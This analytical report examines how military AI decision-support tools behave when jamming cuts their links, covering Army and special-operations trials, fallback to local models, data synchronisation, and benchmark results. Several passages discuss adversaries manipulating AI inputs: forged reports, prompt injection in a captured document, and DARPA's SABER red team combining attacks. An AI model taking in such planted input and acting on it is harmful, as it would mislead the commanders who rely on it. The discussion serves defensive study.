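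The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* gives a more confident account. It describes commanders and soldiers stress-testing the hardware and software in "realistic operations and contested environments" and reports that the Army considers the system ready to scale. The two accounts can both be correct, because the Army held a larger test in May and the division-level exercise at Fort Irwin in the summer, both after the evaluation that GAO describes. But "contested" can mean anything from a few minutes of weak jamming to days without a link, so the word alone gives little indication of how hard the test was.

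At Fort Irwin, connectivity problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the platform. Axios does not report the cause, the duration or what the AI tools did in the meantime. Other soldiers kept whiteboard maps beside their new tablets because they were still learning to use the tablets. Soldiers who draw on a whiteboard know roughly when they last changed it, but a digital map or a model's summary can look current after its data feed has stopped.

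The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the system by the end of September 2032, although no one has publicly settled these questions. It has requested $4 billion for 2027 to continue testing and building the system. GAO criticised the lack of a detailed schedule and a full cost estimate, but did not evaluate the AI tools' answers.

### Centurion and the switch to a local model

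Some companies have designed their products to keep working after the link fails. Legion Intelligence, a San Francisco company, sells Centurion, a portable system that runs AI agents. When connected, it sends requests to approved commercial models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the connection fails, it switches automatically to open-weight models on its own hardware, such as Gemma 4, Nemotron 3 or GPT-OSS 20B.

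In a May press release, Legion Intelligence (2026) reported that Centurion made this change without an operator's help at TE 26-2, a technology experiment run by US Special Operations Command, and then carried out steps of the military's formal planning process on government-supplied data. MeriTalk described the command's call for companies to bring AI agents to such an event at Avon Park, Florida, from 13 to 17 April 2026. Liberty Alliance's page for the event lists decision support among the topics.

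Legion's release describes a successful demonstration of continued operation but does not report how often Centurion switched, how long each switch took or how good the resulting plans were. Even if Centurion had switched ten times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The release also contains no accuracy results, although MeriTalk reports that the command had asked for tools that assess accuracy.

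The switch also changes which model produces the answer. At 4 bits per weight, a 20-billion-weight model needs about 10 gigabytes, so it can fit on a laptop, but it is likely to be weaker than the commercial models it replaces. WARBENCH's small models were much smaller than this, so their low scores do not show how much quality Centurion would lose. The release does not mention notifying users of the switch. If the screen looked the same before and after, an officer might trust the local model's answers as much as the larger model's.

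The demonstration also did not test how a local model performs when new reports stop arriving, because Centurion worked from a prepared set of planning data.

Reports of the demonstration sometimes confuse two versions of the product. ExecutiveBiz (2026) implies that Legion took the new laptop-sized Centurion III to the military exercises. Legion's own release mentions only "Centurion" at these events, with Hewlett Packard Enterprise hardware at TE 26-2. It places the disconnected demonstration of Centurion III at an Intel conference. Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* repeats the claims about the exercises and attributes the account of TE 26-2 to the company, so the trade coverage does not independently confirm those claims.

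### Speed without accuracy at Scarlet Dragon

Legion has published more figures for Scarlet Dragon 26-01, an exercise the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps held in December 2025. The corps' intelligence staff used Legion's software on the military's secret-level network. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, gives these times on its page for the software. The last row concerns Special Operations Command, not the exercise.

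| Task | Before | With Legion's software |
|---|---|---|
| Write an intelligence summary | About 4 hours | About 5 minutes |
| Analyse one target system | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Process situation reports | 8 hours | Less than 1 hour |

Carahsoft's page also claims that soldiers had Centurion working within a day of installation and that most users became proficient within an hour. None of these figures measures whether the summaries were correct or how much review took place. If a summary drew on 30 reports and the five minutes included checking them, the analyst would have had at most ten seconds for each. The staff could add an hour of checking and still save almost three hours.

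Legion also describes "contested communications conditions" at the exercise without explaining what failed on the network or for how long. According to Carahsoft's page, the time savings were on the secret network, so the software may have had a working connection when it achieved them. If so, the five-minute summary is evidence of how the software performs in ordinary use rather than under jamming.

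The Army's own account does not resolve this. St Clair (2025), in *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*, describes aircraft, radars and a rocket-launcher crew sharing target data through Maven, but mentions neither Legion nor a severed link. Sean Benson, an imagery technician with the corps, told St Clair that the exercise had no "defined timelines or deliverables" and that the staff would try any promising idea. This freedom is useful for developing software, but it makes the exercise weak evidence of reliability, because without a standard set in advance, a developer can report whatever went well.

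Analysts could test reliability in the same setting by preparing questions with known answers and having the software answer some with the link and some without it. Other analysts would mark the answers without knowing whether the link was available. The test would need about 200 questions in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in correct answers from 90 to 80 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. At five minutes per answer, 400 answers would take about 33 hours of running time, which several machines could complete during a week-long exercise.

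### The pilot in the Pacific

Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* describes the work of Bala Selvam, who became chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific in early 2025. He said the data centre the command needed was 9,000 miles from the regional headquarters in Hawaii, too far to transfer large amounts of data efficiently.

Distance alone delays a typed question very little. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so travelling 9,000 miles and back takes about 145 milliseconds. A staff officer would hardly notice this delay in a summary that takes several seconds to generate. The delay matters much more for split inference, as Cunningham's projections showed. Large transfers of images and sensor data also slow down because they compete for limited satellite capacity.

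Before choosing any technology, Selvam asked senior leaders to list what they expected their staff to do. He thought they would list hundreds of items, but they listed about ten. He then took away the staff's computers, wrote their tasks on whiteboards and made them enter their information in person at the operations centre. People got a tool back only after they could explain which task it would help with. At first the tool was a spreadsheet or a presentation slide, and later it was Palantir's software.

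Selvam's purpose was to define the staff's work, not to test it under jamming. But the exercise did force the staff to work without its usual tools, and it produced written procedures that might help after a real loss of connection. The resulting plan divides tasks between people and AI agents in advance. Joshua Hobgood of Amazon Web Services (AWS), who worked on the design, gave the example of a commander who assigns six of ten tasks to people and four to agents. If the agents failed, the staff would at least know which four tasks to take back.

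Selvam and Hobgood planned small groups of computers that could each support a battalion, instead of larger ones for a division. Smaller sites need less power and may be harder for an enemy to target. The original design assumed that connections would last until a conflict began and that most of the AI processing would happen in AWS's cloud. They later concluded that smaller models could do more of that processing near the troops.

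The system was meant to learn continuously by exchanging data with the cloud, but a war would probably cut that exchange just when conditions were changing fastest. Hobgood said that smaller models now give "the best results", but Defense One reports no comparison of their answers with those of larger models, and no test with the network cut. *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running when the cloud goes down* (Tucker, 2026) describes a related problem that the Marine Corps is looking at.

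Some of the new methods for moving data have already been used in war. Describing the War Data Platform, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that the department had added dozens of data feeds in real time during Operation Epic Fury. The platform drew on some 4,000 sources by May 2026. His statement shows that the department could connect new feeds quickly in wartime, but not how the applications behaved when a feed stopped or delivered false information.

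### Would a misleading answer become public?

None of these published accounts of exercises describes a generative model misleading a commander because of jamming, spoofing or hostile input. The accounts cover a small part of military use, and most of the information came from the organisations that ran the tests or sold the products. Whether such a case has occurred elsewhere is unknown.

Opportunities for an incident are growing. Defense One (2026) reported in May that US special operations units already use generative AI "heavily" for tasks such as allocating resources and deploying forces, and have begun to explore it for tactical operations. Most of their tools still depend on the cloud. GenAI.mil is less than a year old and there is little experience of such tools in combat, so even a serious weakness might not yet have caused a visible failure.

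An incident could also remain hidden. Armed forces have good reason to classify a failure that an enemy could repeat. Staff might not recognise the model's part in the failure, because a commander who sends the reserve to the wrong crossing may have had several sources of information. An investigator would need to know which reports the model received, which were missing and what the officer read. The NGC2 prototype of September 2025 kept no record of its users' actions, so some of this evidence would not have existed for that version.

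Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that at least one such incident has occurred, then searches all public records and finds none. How far that estimate should fall depends on how likely a real incident would be to become public.

| Chance that a real incident would become public | Belief that one has occurred, after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

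The last row would reasonably describe a civilian airline crash, which is very hard to hide. An incorrect paragraph generated on a classified network is probably much closer to the first row, so even a thorough search that found nothing would tell an outsider very little.

### DARPA's attempt to test attacks in realistic conditions

Deliberate tests can provide evidence even when no incident has become public. On the page for its *SABER* programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), DARPA says that researchers have shown many ways to manipulate AI, but usually in simulations or under controlled physical conditions. It adds that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the security risks of battlefield AI remain largely unknown.

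This statement can support two opposite guesses. Attacks may be much harder in the field, where smoke, movement and changing light can spoil a carefully designed image and the attacker knows little about the target. They may also be easier, because a real enemy can attack the sensors, network and model at once, while most laboratory studies test one method. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that researchers had not fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks to cause real harm.

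An enemy might do more harm by combining attacks. Suppose a self-driving supply vehicle checks road signs against its map and satellite position, and ignores any sign that makes no sense there. A false sign alone then does little harm. If the enemy also jams satellite navigation, the vehicle can no longer check the sign this way and may obey it. Testing each attack separately could miss this danger.

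DARPA's SABER programme is meant to set up a standing red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The team would attack AI systems in a series of exercises, with new methods added as the work proceeds, and others would evaluate the results. DARPA planned four stages over 24 months, and proposals were due on 6 May 2025, so on that schedule the programme could not finish before May 2027. The results may also be secret, since a detailed account of successful attacks would help an enemy.

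SABER's targets are autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years, not language models that advise a staff. It could still provide evidence about the start of the information chain, because a drone that misidentifies vehicles may send a wrong caption to the brigade. It will provide much less evidence about prompt injection in a captured document, or about whether an officer notices that a summary is wrong. Answering those questions would require a similar exercise with a language model, a working staff and a red team that could jam the links and plant reports.

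### Recommendations from the Atlantic Council

In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Daniels (2026) advises US forces to assume that they will have poor connections or none in most future operations. He argues that AI could help them, for instance by piecing together fragmentary information about events, but that testing, training and rules about authority have fallen behind the technology.

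Daniels recommends testing and attacking AI systems under battlefield conditions absent from their training. The analysis of channel noise by He and colleagues supports this. But tests of decision support would have to include missing and false reports as well as weak signals.

He also wants the Pentagon to clarify who has authority over an AI system throughout its life. Otherwise, a brigade that has lost contact with higher headquarters would have to guess whether it may remove a suspicious document from the store, return to an older model or switch the tool off. Third, he recommends creating faster ways for soldiers to report problems to developers. Jamming could interrupt those reports too, so a unit would need a way to record faults until the link returned.

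The report draws partly on John Deere's and Tesla's experience in gaining users' trust in autonomous machines. The comparison is useful for training and software updates but of limited use in war, because farmers and drivers can often see at once when a machine leaves its intended path and rarely face an opponent who is trying to deceive it. An officer reading a summary of reports from 20 kilometres away cannot see errors as readily and does face such an opponent.

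Daniels hopes that military education will give servicemembers "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt" about AI. In the aircraft experiments, people both accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice, so training aimed mainly at reducing doubt would address only the second error. Leidos, Primer AI, Latent AI and Edge Case supported the report, and companies that work on military AI may gain if forces trust it and buy more of it. The Atlantic Council requires donors to leave it in control of the content, and Daniels takes sole responsibility for the analysis.

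## Tests of fallback designs: local models, synchronised data and warnings to the user

Daniels expects US forces to have poor connections or none in most future operations. If so, a decision-support system needs a plan for when its link fails. Engineers have proposed many parts of such a plan and tested a few. Suppose the brigade normally sends its questions to a large model in a data centre and keeps a small model on a laptop at headquarters. Jamming begins at 05:00, twenty minutes before the patrol reports the pontoon bridge.

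### A system built to lose its link

The software first has to detect that the link is down. A common method is a heartbeat, a tiny message that the two ends exchange every few seconds. If heartbeats go out every 5 seconds and the software switches to the fallback after three misses in a row, it reacts within about 15 seconds. But on a weak link that loses 20 percent of its packets at random, three misses in a row happen by chance four or five times an hour, so the system would keep switching back and forth. Waiting for six misses reduces the false alarms to about one a day but delays the switch to 30 seconds.

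Systems that split one model across several machines need more detailed monitoring. *Intelligent Orchestration of Distributed Large Foundation Model Inference at the Edge* (Koch, Djuhera and Binotto, 2025) proposes a program that tracks each machine's load and memory and each link's speed and delay. A second program then decides whether to keep the current split, move parts of the model to other machines, or divide the model at different layers. The design is for smart cities and factories, and the second program needs working links to the machines it directs.

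A heartbeat also does not show who has stopped reporting, so the software needs a list of expected reports. With that list, it can tell the officer that a patrol due to report every half hour has been silent since 04:40.

The next step is to send the officer's question to the local model, as Centurion did automatically in its demonstration. The model must already be on the laptop, because downloading a 10-gigabyte model at one megabit per second would take about 22 hours.

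The local model then works from the documents that reached the brigade before 05:00, which may leave out a great deal. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller*, David Wiltse, the chief data and AI officer of US European Command, said about 200 live sources fed the command's picture of events, up from about three. Most of the data the command needed came from other organisations. A headquarters that relies this heavily on outside sources has to decide in advance which reports, maps and manuals to copy.

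Ordinary software should attach a time and a source to each item the model uses. At 06:00, a good reply to the question about the crossings would be: "The newest sighting, by drone at 04:10, was of six vehicles near the ford. Nothing has arrived from the southern patrol since 04:40. The current crossing is unknown."

The software should also offer fewer tasks while the link is down. It can still reasonably look up a bridge's weight limit in a manual, but it should not name the crossing the enemy is using now. Commanders in the Pacific pilot that Defense One described could add a second, shorter list of tasks for agents to do without a connection.

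When the link returns, the two sides have to reconcile their records, and they should send text first. Five hundred written reports of 200 bytes each take less than a second at one megabit per second, but a hundred 5-megabyte photographs take more than an hour. The software should then check which answers given during the outage conflict with the new reports. If the patrol's sighting arrives at 06:40, an officer who read "the ford" at 06:00 should receive a correction without asking again.

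### Four analysts and three offline models

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested a system for the middle of this sequence, in which a local model answers from stored documents and cites them. They ran it on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. The software divides manuals into passages of 1,024 tokens and finds the 20 closest to a question. A second program compares these with the question more carefully and passes the best five, at most, to the model. Each passage keeps its document title and page number so that an analyst can look it up. The passages are not labelled with a date, which would be a serious gap if the store held patrol reports.

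Four image analysts from the Brazilian Air Force and three local models answered the same ten multiple-choice questions, in Portuguese, about radio waves and antennas. The analysts could consult the manual and took 15 to 42 minutes. Three analysts got all ten right and the fourth got eight.

| Model | Correct, answer only | Time | Correct, with justification | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 8 | 7.1 min | 8 | 20.3 min |
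| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion | 8 | 23.7 min | 8 | 38.0 min |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 7 | 0.5 min | 5 | 7.4 min |

According to the paper's summary, the system, running Qwen, "matches the human score", but it matched only the lowest of the four analysts' scores. The analyst with that score finished in 15 minutes; Qwen was faster when it gave only a letter and slower when it added the short justification needed to check the answer. Because the test had only ten questions, Qwen's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent.

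Llama did worse when it had to give an explanation. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in the explanation leads a small model to the wrong option. The tests with and without explanations also used different settings for the randomness of the models' output, so the explanation may not be the only cause. The two larger models were slow mainly because they did not fit in the laptop's graphics memory, so the laptop had to keep moving data in and out.

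The system can also process images with a vision-language model, but the test scored only text, and no analyst used the assistant. In a separate exercise, the analysts wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated its mental demand at 6.0 out of 7. The assistant could therefore reduce their effort, but by how much is unknown. Dantas and colleagues call the study a pilot and have planned a second stage in which the same analysts work with the assistant.

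When a user gives an answer a thumbs-down and adds a comment, the software automatically turns the comment into an instruction for later answers. This adapts the model without retraining, but it could cause trouble in a unit that is cut off for long, because a mistaken or hostile comment would become an instruction too. Two isolated headquarters could also end up with different instructions, which they would have to reconcile along with their reports.

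### A larger local model against GPT-5

The strongest published result for a local military model comes from the company that makes it. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) further trained an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights on 1.6 million questions and answers drawn from military documents. They compared it with GPT-5, then one of the best commercial models, on four test sets. These contained 5,768 questions in total and covered combat arms, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. They ran both models on each test at three levels of reasoning effort.

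EdgeRunner 20B did better than GPT-5 in three of the twelve comparisons and worse in two. The other seven showed no statistically significant difference, but this doesn't show that the models were equally good. At medium effort, for example, EdgeRunner made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 on the cyber questions, but there were only 142 questions and the margin of uncertainty was larger than the difference. On medicine at high effort, one of the two comparisons in which it did worse, it made about 69 percent more errors.

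Outsiders can't easily check these results. The company keeps the questions secret for security reasons, although US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. It gives error rates only relative to GPT-5's, so readers can't tell how often the models were wrong. A language model marked the answers. The company produced three of the four test sets with an adapted version of the software that wrote the training questions. Army officers vetted these sets and the researchers removed near-duplicates, but EdgeRunner may still have had an advantage because the style of the questions was familiar.

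In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a far larger gap between local and commercial models. The two results are compatible, because EdgeRunner has at least five times as many weights as the small models in WARBENCH and was tested on questions with answers in official publications, whereas the WARBENCH models had to plan for an unfamiliar situation. A fallback model may therefore be nearly as good as a remote one for looking up doctrine but much worse for drafting a course of action, which is a reason to limit its tasks.

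Speed is less of a problem than it was on the Brazilian laptop. FitzGerald and colleagues measured how fast the original OpenAI model processes input and generates output on three machines. The table uses these measurements to estimate how long each machine would take to handle a 4,000-token bundle of reports. The last column assumes 2,625 output tokens, which is FitzGerald and colleagues' estimate for an answer that includes reasoning.

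| Hardware | 200-token summary | Answer with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop with an Nvidia RTX 5090 | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| MacBook Pro (M4 Max) | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| MacBook Air (M3) | 20 seconds | 2 minutes |

A small model can also query a database instead of reading documents. *Natural Language Interaction with Databases on Edge Devices* (2025) tested models of 1 to 10 billion weights on questions such as "What is the location of tower 4?" Each model first translated the question into a database query and then turned the result into a sentence. Every model scored above 71 percent on the second step, and all but one did better on it than on the first. A database has an advantage for a disconnected unit because it can return an empty result, which ordinary software can display as "no record". But a badly written query can also return nothing, so the officer should be able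 to see what the software searched for.

Other offline systems are in use without published accuracy scores. One vendor, Google Cloud, describes an Air Force exercise in which a system with no outside connection answered maintenance questions from hundreds of pages of manuals.

### A distant model or a server at headquarters?

A brigade could avoid much of the drop in quality by running a large model at its own headquarters. WARBENCH scores give a rough idea of when this would be the better choice. With a distant model, the brigade would have a score of 0.84 while the link worked and 0.17 when it fell back to a 3-billion-parameter model. With a large open model on a forward server, it would have about 0.69 with or without an outside link. That figure is for Qwen3.5-397B without explicit reasoning; Li and colleagues scored the same model at 0.72 with it.

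If the outside link is up for a fraction a of the time, the first option has an average score of 0.84a + 0.17(1 − a). This equals the forward server's score of 0.69 when a = (0.69 − 0.17)/(0.84 − 0.17) = 0.78. The forward server therefore has the higher average score if the link is up less than about 78 percent of the time.

| Link available | Distant model, small fallback | Forward server only | Distant model, forward server as fallback |
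|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 78% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

A brigade with both the forward server and the distant model does best in every row, so the 78 percent threshold applies only if it has to choose between them. The threshold also depends on how well the fallback laptop model scores. If a better laptop model scored 0.50, the forward server would be the better choice only when the link was up less than 56 percent of the time. No WARBENCH scores have been published for models between 4 billion and several hundred billion weights, so it is unclear whether 0.50 is realistic for a laptop.

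Availability has to be measured over important decisions rather than hours, because a link might work for 90 percent of a week but only 40 percent of the time during an enemy attack, when jamming is heaviest and the staff most needs a plan. The distant model with the small fallback would average 0.77 over the week and 0.44 during the attack.

The calculation leaves out the server's memory, power and cooling needs. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen3.5-397B needs about 199 gigabytes of memory, while the laptop in the WARBENCH tests had 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. Li and colleagues ran the large model through its maker's cloud service, so its score after quantization is unknown. The laptop's graphics processor drew about 150 watts. A server for the large model needs several processors more powerful than the laptop's, as well as a generator and cooling. This equipment adds weight and gives off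 heat that an enemy can detect.

The brigade may also have to switch the server off when it moves, or may lose it to a strike. If the server is unavailable 20 percent of the time and the staff uses the small model during those periods, the forward option averages 0.59 and the threshold falls from 78 to 62 percent. An enemy who captures the server also gets the model and its documents. The smaller battalion sites in the Pacific plan might be harder to find, but they would hold smaller models, for which nobody has published scores.

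Jamming also affects the information the forward model receives, and its score of 0.69 assumes complete information. If it lost the same share of its score as Claude Opus 4.6 did with 60 percent of the sentences missing, it would drop to about 0.43. Depending on which links the enemy jams, a forward server might keep receiving reports from nearby units that a distant data centre would miss, or it might lose most of its sources while the data centre keeps its own.

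### Sharing reports without a central server

A local model is only as current as its documents, so the brigade also needs a way to move reports when the usual server is out of reach. Suppose the patrol and the brigade can each reach a distant server 70 percent of the time. If the two links fail independently, both work at once 49 percent of the time, even if the patrol is only a kilometre from headquarters.

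In peer-to-peer synchronisation, each device keeps its own copy of the shared records and passes changes to any other device it can reach. For example, three vehicles between the patrol and the brigade might each be able to relay a report over two links that each work 70 percent of the time. If the links fail independently, at least one route works 87 percent of the time. A jammer that covered the whole area would reduce this advantage by breaking all the links together. Even then, a vehicle could store the report and pass it on late, after driving out of the jammed area.

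The US Marine Corps is examining this approach in Project Dynamis, its programme for sharing data among sensors, staffs and weapons. According to Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*, the project will evaluate software from Ditto, which began by keeping commercial devices connected when their cloud service failed. Eric Hanft of Ditto said that devices in a system built around a server depend on it even when they are close together. ExecutiveBiz's *USMC to Evaluate Ditto Software for Project Dynamis Advanced Networking* (2026) lists Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and military ad-hoc radios among the links the software can use. The evaluation concerns a network for sensitive but unclassified data.

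*Project Dynamis Accelerates Development of Next Generation Battle Management Command and Control* (2026), published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes a Marine Corps trial from 26 January to 6 February that connected decentralised networking capabilities for the first time, with command nodes from four locations. The U.S. Marine Corps adds that the team worked on ways for lower-level units to use Maven's data when bandwidth is limited and communications are denied or degraded. But Defense One points out that it is hard to find out whether anyone cut the connection to the cloud in the project's tests. Hanft said that US special operations and Nordic forces had experimented with Ditto's software, without giving results.

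### Two versions of the same morning

Copies of the data that can be changed separately can also come to disagree. For example, when jamming separates brigade headquarters from the battalion in the south at 05:00, headquarters has the drone's photograph of the ford, while the battalion has the patrol's report of the pontoon bridge. Each local model summarises its own store accurately, but the model at headquarters names the ford and the battalion's model names the southern bank. Both staffs may be confident, and neither can see the other's evidence.

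When the link returns, the simplest rule is to keep the version of each record with the latest timestamp. This works badly if two people have edited the same record. Suppose headquarters marked the southern bank as clear at 05:10 and the battalion marked it as occupied at 05:20. If the clock at headquarters is 15 minutes fast, its entry is stamped 05:25 and replaces the battalion's. An enemy could cause such clock errors by spoofing satellite navigation, because many military systems set their clocks by the same signals.

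Version vectors avoid this problem by counting changes instead of comparing clocks. Both sides start with a record in which headquarters has made three changes and the battalion two, written (3, 2). After each side makes one more edit, headquarters holds (4, 2) and the battalion holds (3, 3). Each copy now includes a change that the other lacks, so the software can detect that the edits were made separately and keep both. If headquarters held (4, 2) and the battalion still had (3, 2), the battalion's copy would simply be out of date.

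This method detects that two entries conflict but can't show which is correct. If the software gives both to a language model, the model may rely on one and omit the disagreement, as models often did in the tests with conflicting documents. The interface should therefore show the officer both entries directly.

Merging can also make a report that reaches headquarters by two routes look like two sightings, unless it keeps one permanent identifier from its first sender. If the battalion removes a forged report during the outage and headquarters still has it, synchronisation could copy the forgery back unless the system also records the deletion. Defense One's article does not explain how Ditto's software handles conflicting versions, which would be important to evaluate.

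### What signatures, age labels and cross-checks are worth

A digital signature lets the receiver check which device sent a report and whether anyone has changed it. The sender's device computes the signature from the report and a secret key, and changing even one character of the report makes the check fail. The signed data should include a sequence number, because an enemy could otherwise record a genuine report and send it again the next day. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long and takes about half a millisecond to send at one megabit per second.

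In the five-report example, discarding the two forged reports, as if they had been lost, raises the majority's chance of being right from 0.512 to 0.896. The benefit disappears if the enemy has captured a radio with a valid key. Headquarters can cancel the key, but the cancellation has to travel over the same jammed network, so an isolated unit may keep trusting the captured radio for hours.

Ahmed and colleagues measured the benefit of age labels and found that stating an expiry date helped large models much more than stating only the date of the question. The small models that a unit is most likely to carry benefited less, so the software itself should either remove expired reports, such as vehicle positions more than 30 minutes old, from the prompt or warn the user.

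No published experiment has tested whether staff officers act on such a label. The West Point cadets responded to an uninformative description of their helper, so officers might also respond to an accurate label. But a warning beside every answer could lose its effect.

The value of a cross-check depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose the software names a crossing only if two sources agree, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64 of 100 cases and both are wrong in 4. A single source would be wrong in 20, so the rule prevents 16 errors, but it leaves the officer without an answer in the 32 cases where the sources disagree. If both sources rely on the same satellite signals, one spoofer can make them agree on the wrong place, and the rule won't prevent the error.

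The same rule performs much worse when one source is forged. If the enemy controls one of the two sources and always names the wrong crossing, the sources agree only when the genuine source is also wrong. The system then abstains in 80 of 100 cases, and all 20 of its answers are wrong. The rule still helps, because following the forged source alone would have produced 100 wrong answers. If someone was counting abstentions, the jump from 32 to 80 would also be a sign that something had changed.

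### Who decides when to give no answer?

Models rarely abstained on their own in WARBENCH and the civilian tests, which is the argument for putting abstention rules in ordinary software. A program that compares a timestamp with a 30-minute limit will apply the limit every time.

Fixed rules have weaknesses too. Dantas and colleagues discard any passage whose relevance score is below 0.1, which keeps unrelated text away from the model. But the score measures how well a passage matches the question, so a forged report about the right crossing would pass. A time limit can also help a jammer. An enemy who knows that the system will not name a position after 30 minutes without a new report can stop it from naming one by blocking reports for 31 minutes.

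The staff therefore needs a more useful response than a refusal. The system can still show the old sighting, marked as expired, and name the unit most likely to have newer information. In the river example, the officer can then send a runner to the southern patrol or ask for another drone flight before the commander moves the reserve.

### A vehicle network and the enemy it assumes

*A Communication-Centric 6G–LLM Architecture for Scalable Tactical Autonomous Defense Vehicle Networks* (Khurshid, Javaid and Saeed, June 2026) proposes a design that combines many of these safeguards. It is meant for groups of self-driving military vehicles connected by 6G, the planned next generation of mobile networks. A language model with 7 billion weights on a nearby server turns each vehicle's observations into a short message with five fields: the object's identity, the system's confidence, the object's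 location, the mission context and a recommended action.

The proposal includes sensible checks. The software compares each message with the vehicle's sensor results and recent history, and neighbouring vehicles look for inconsistent interpretations. If confidence is low, the system can resend the message, use a simpler summary or ask a person to confirm. Restricting the model to fixed fields also leaves less room for invented details. The case for these checks rests on their design, because the paper reports no measurements of how many errors each would catch.

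Khurshid and colleagues simulated fleets of 5 to 30 vehicles, with 500 runs for each configuration. At 30 vehicles, their design had a mission success rate of 82.9 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for a 5G network with conventional AI in the cloud. A mission counted as a success if coordination took less than 100 milliseconds, no long outage occurred and the vehicles stayed synchronised. These criteria do not test whether the fleet's decisions were correct, so a mission could count as a success even if the fleet agreed to intercept a friendly vehicle.

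The simulated jamming was also mild. It occurred with a probability of 10 to 12 percent and lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, which was 15 to 25 decibels without jamming, by 5 to 10 decibels. In the worst case, before fading, the signal would still be about three times as strong as the noise. By Shannon's formula, the design's one-gigahertz channel could then carry about 2 gigabits per second, roughly 15 times what the 30 vehicles were sending. The simulation did not test the stronger jamming that an enemy could produce by concentrating more power on the link.

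The security of the design depends on further assumptions, which Khurshid and colleagues acknowledge. The program that predicts threats was trained on labelled signatures of known threats, and they say it may perform worse against new or adaptive methods. An adaptive enemy would have good reason to change the signals that the program recognises. Authentication relies on a shared ledger that confirms each transaction in under 10 milliseconds when few machines take part. They leave to later research whether the ledger would work with large fleets, or with captured machines that send false confirmations.

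An enemy could attack that authentication step without breaking any cryptography, by delaying the messages between the machines that maintain the ledger. Confirmation could then take far longer than 10 milliseconds, and the vehicles would have to either wait, which uses up their 100-millisecond limit, or accept unverified messages. The human check runs into the same limit, because a person needs at least several seconds to look at a doubtful message. If the simulation counted that time as coordination delay, every mission in which the system asked a person would be a failure.
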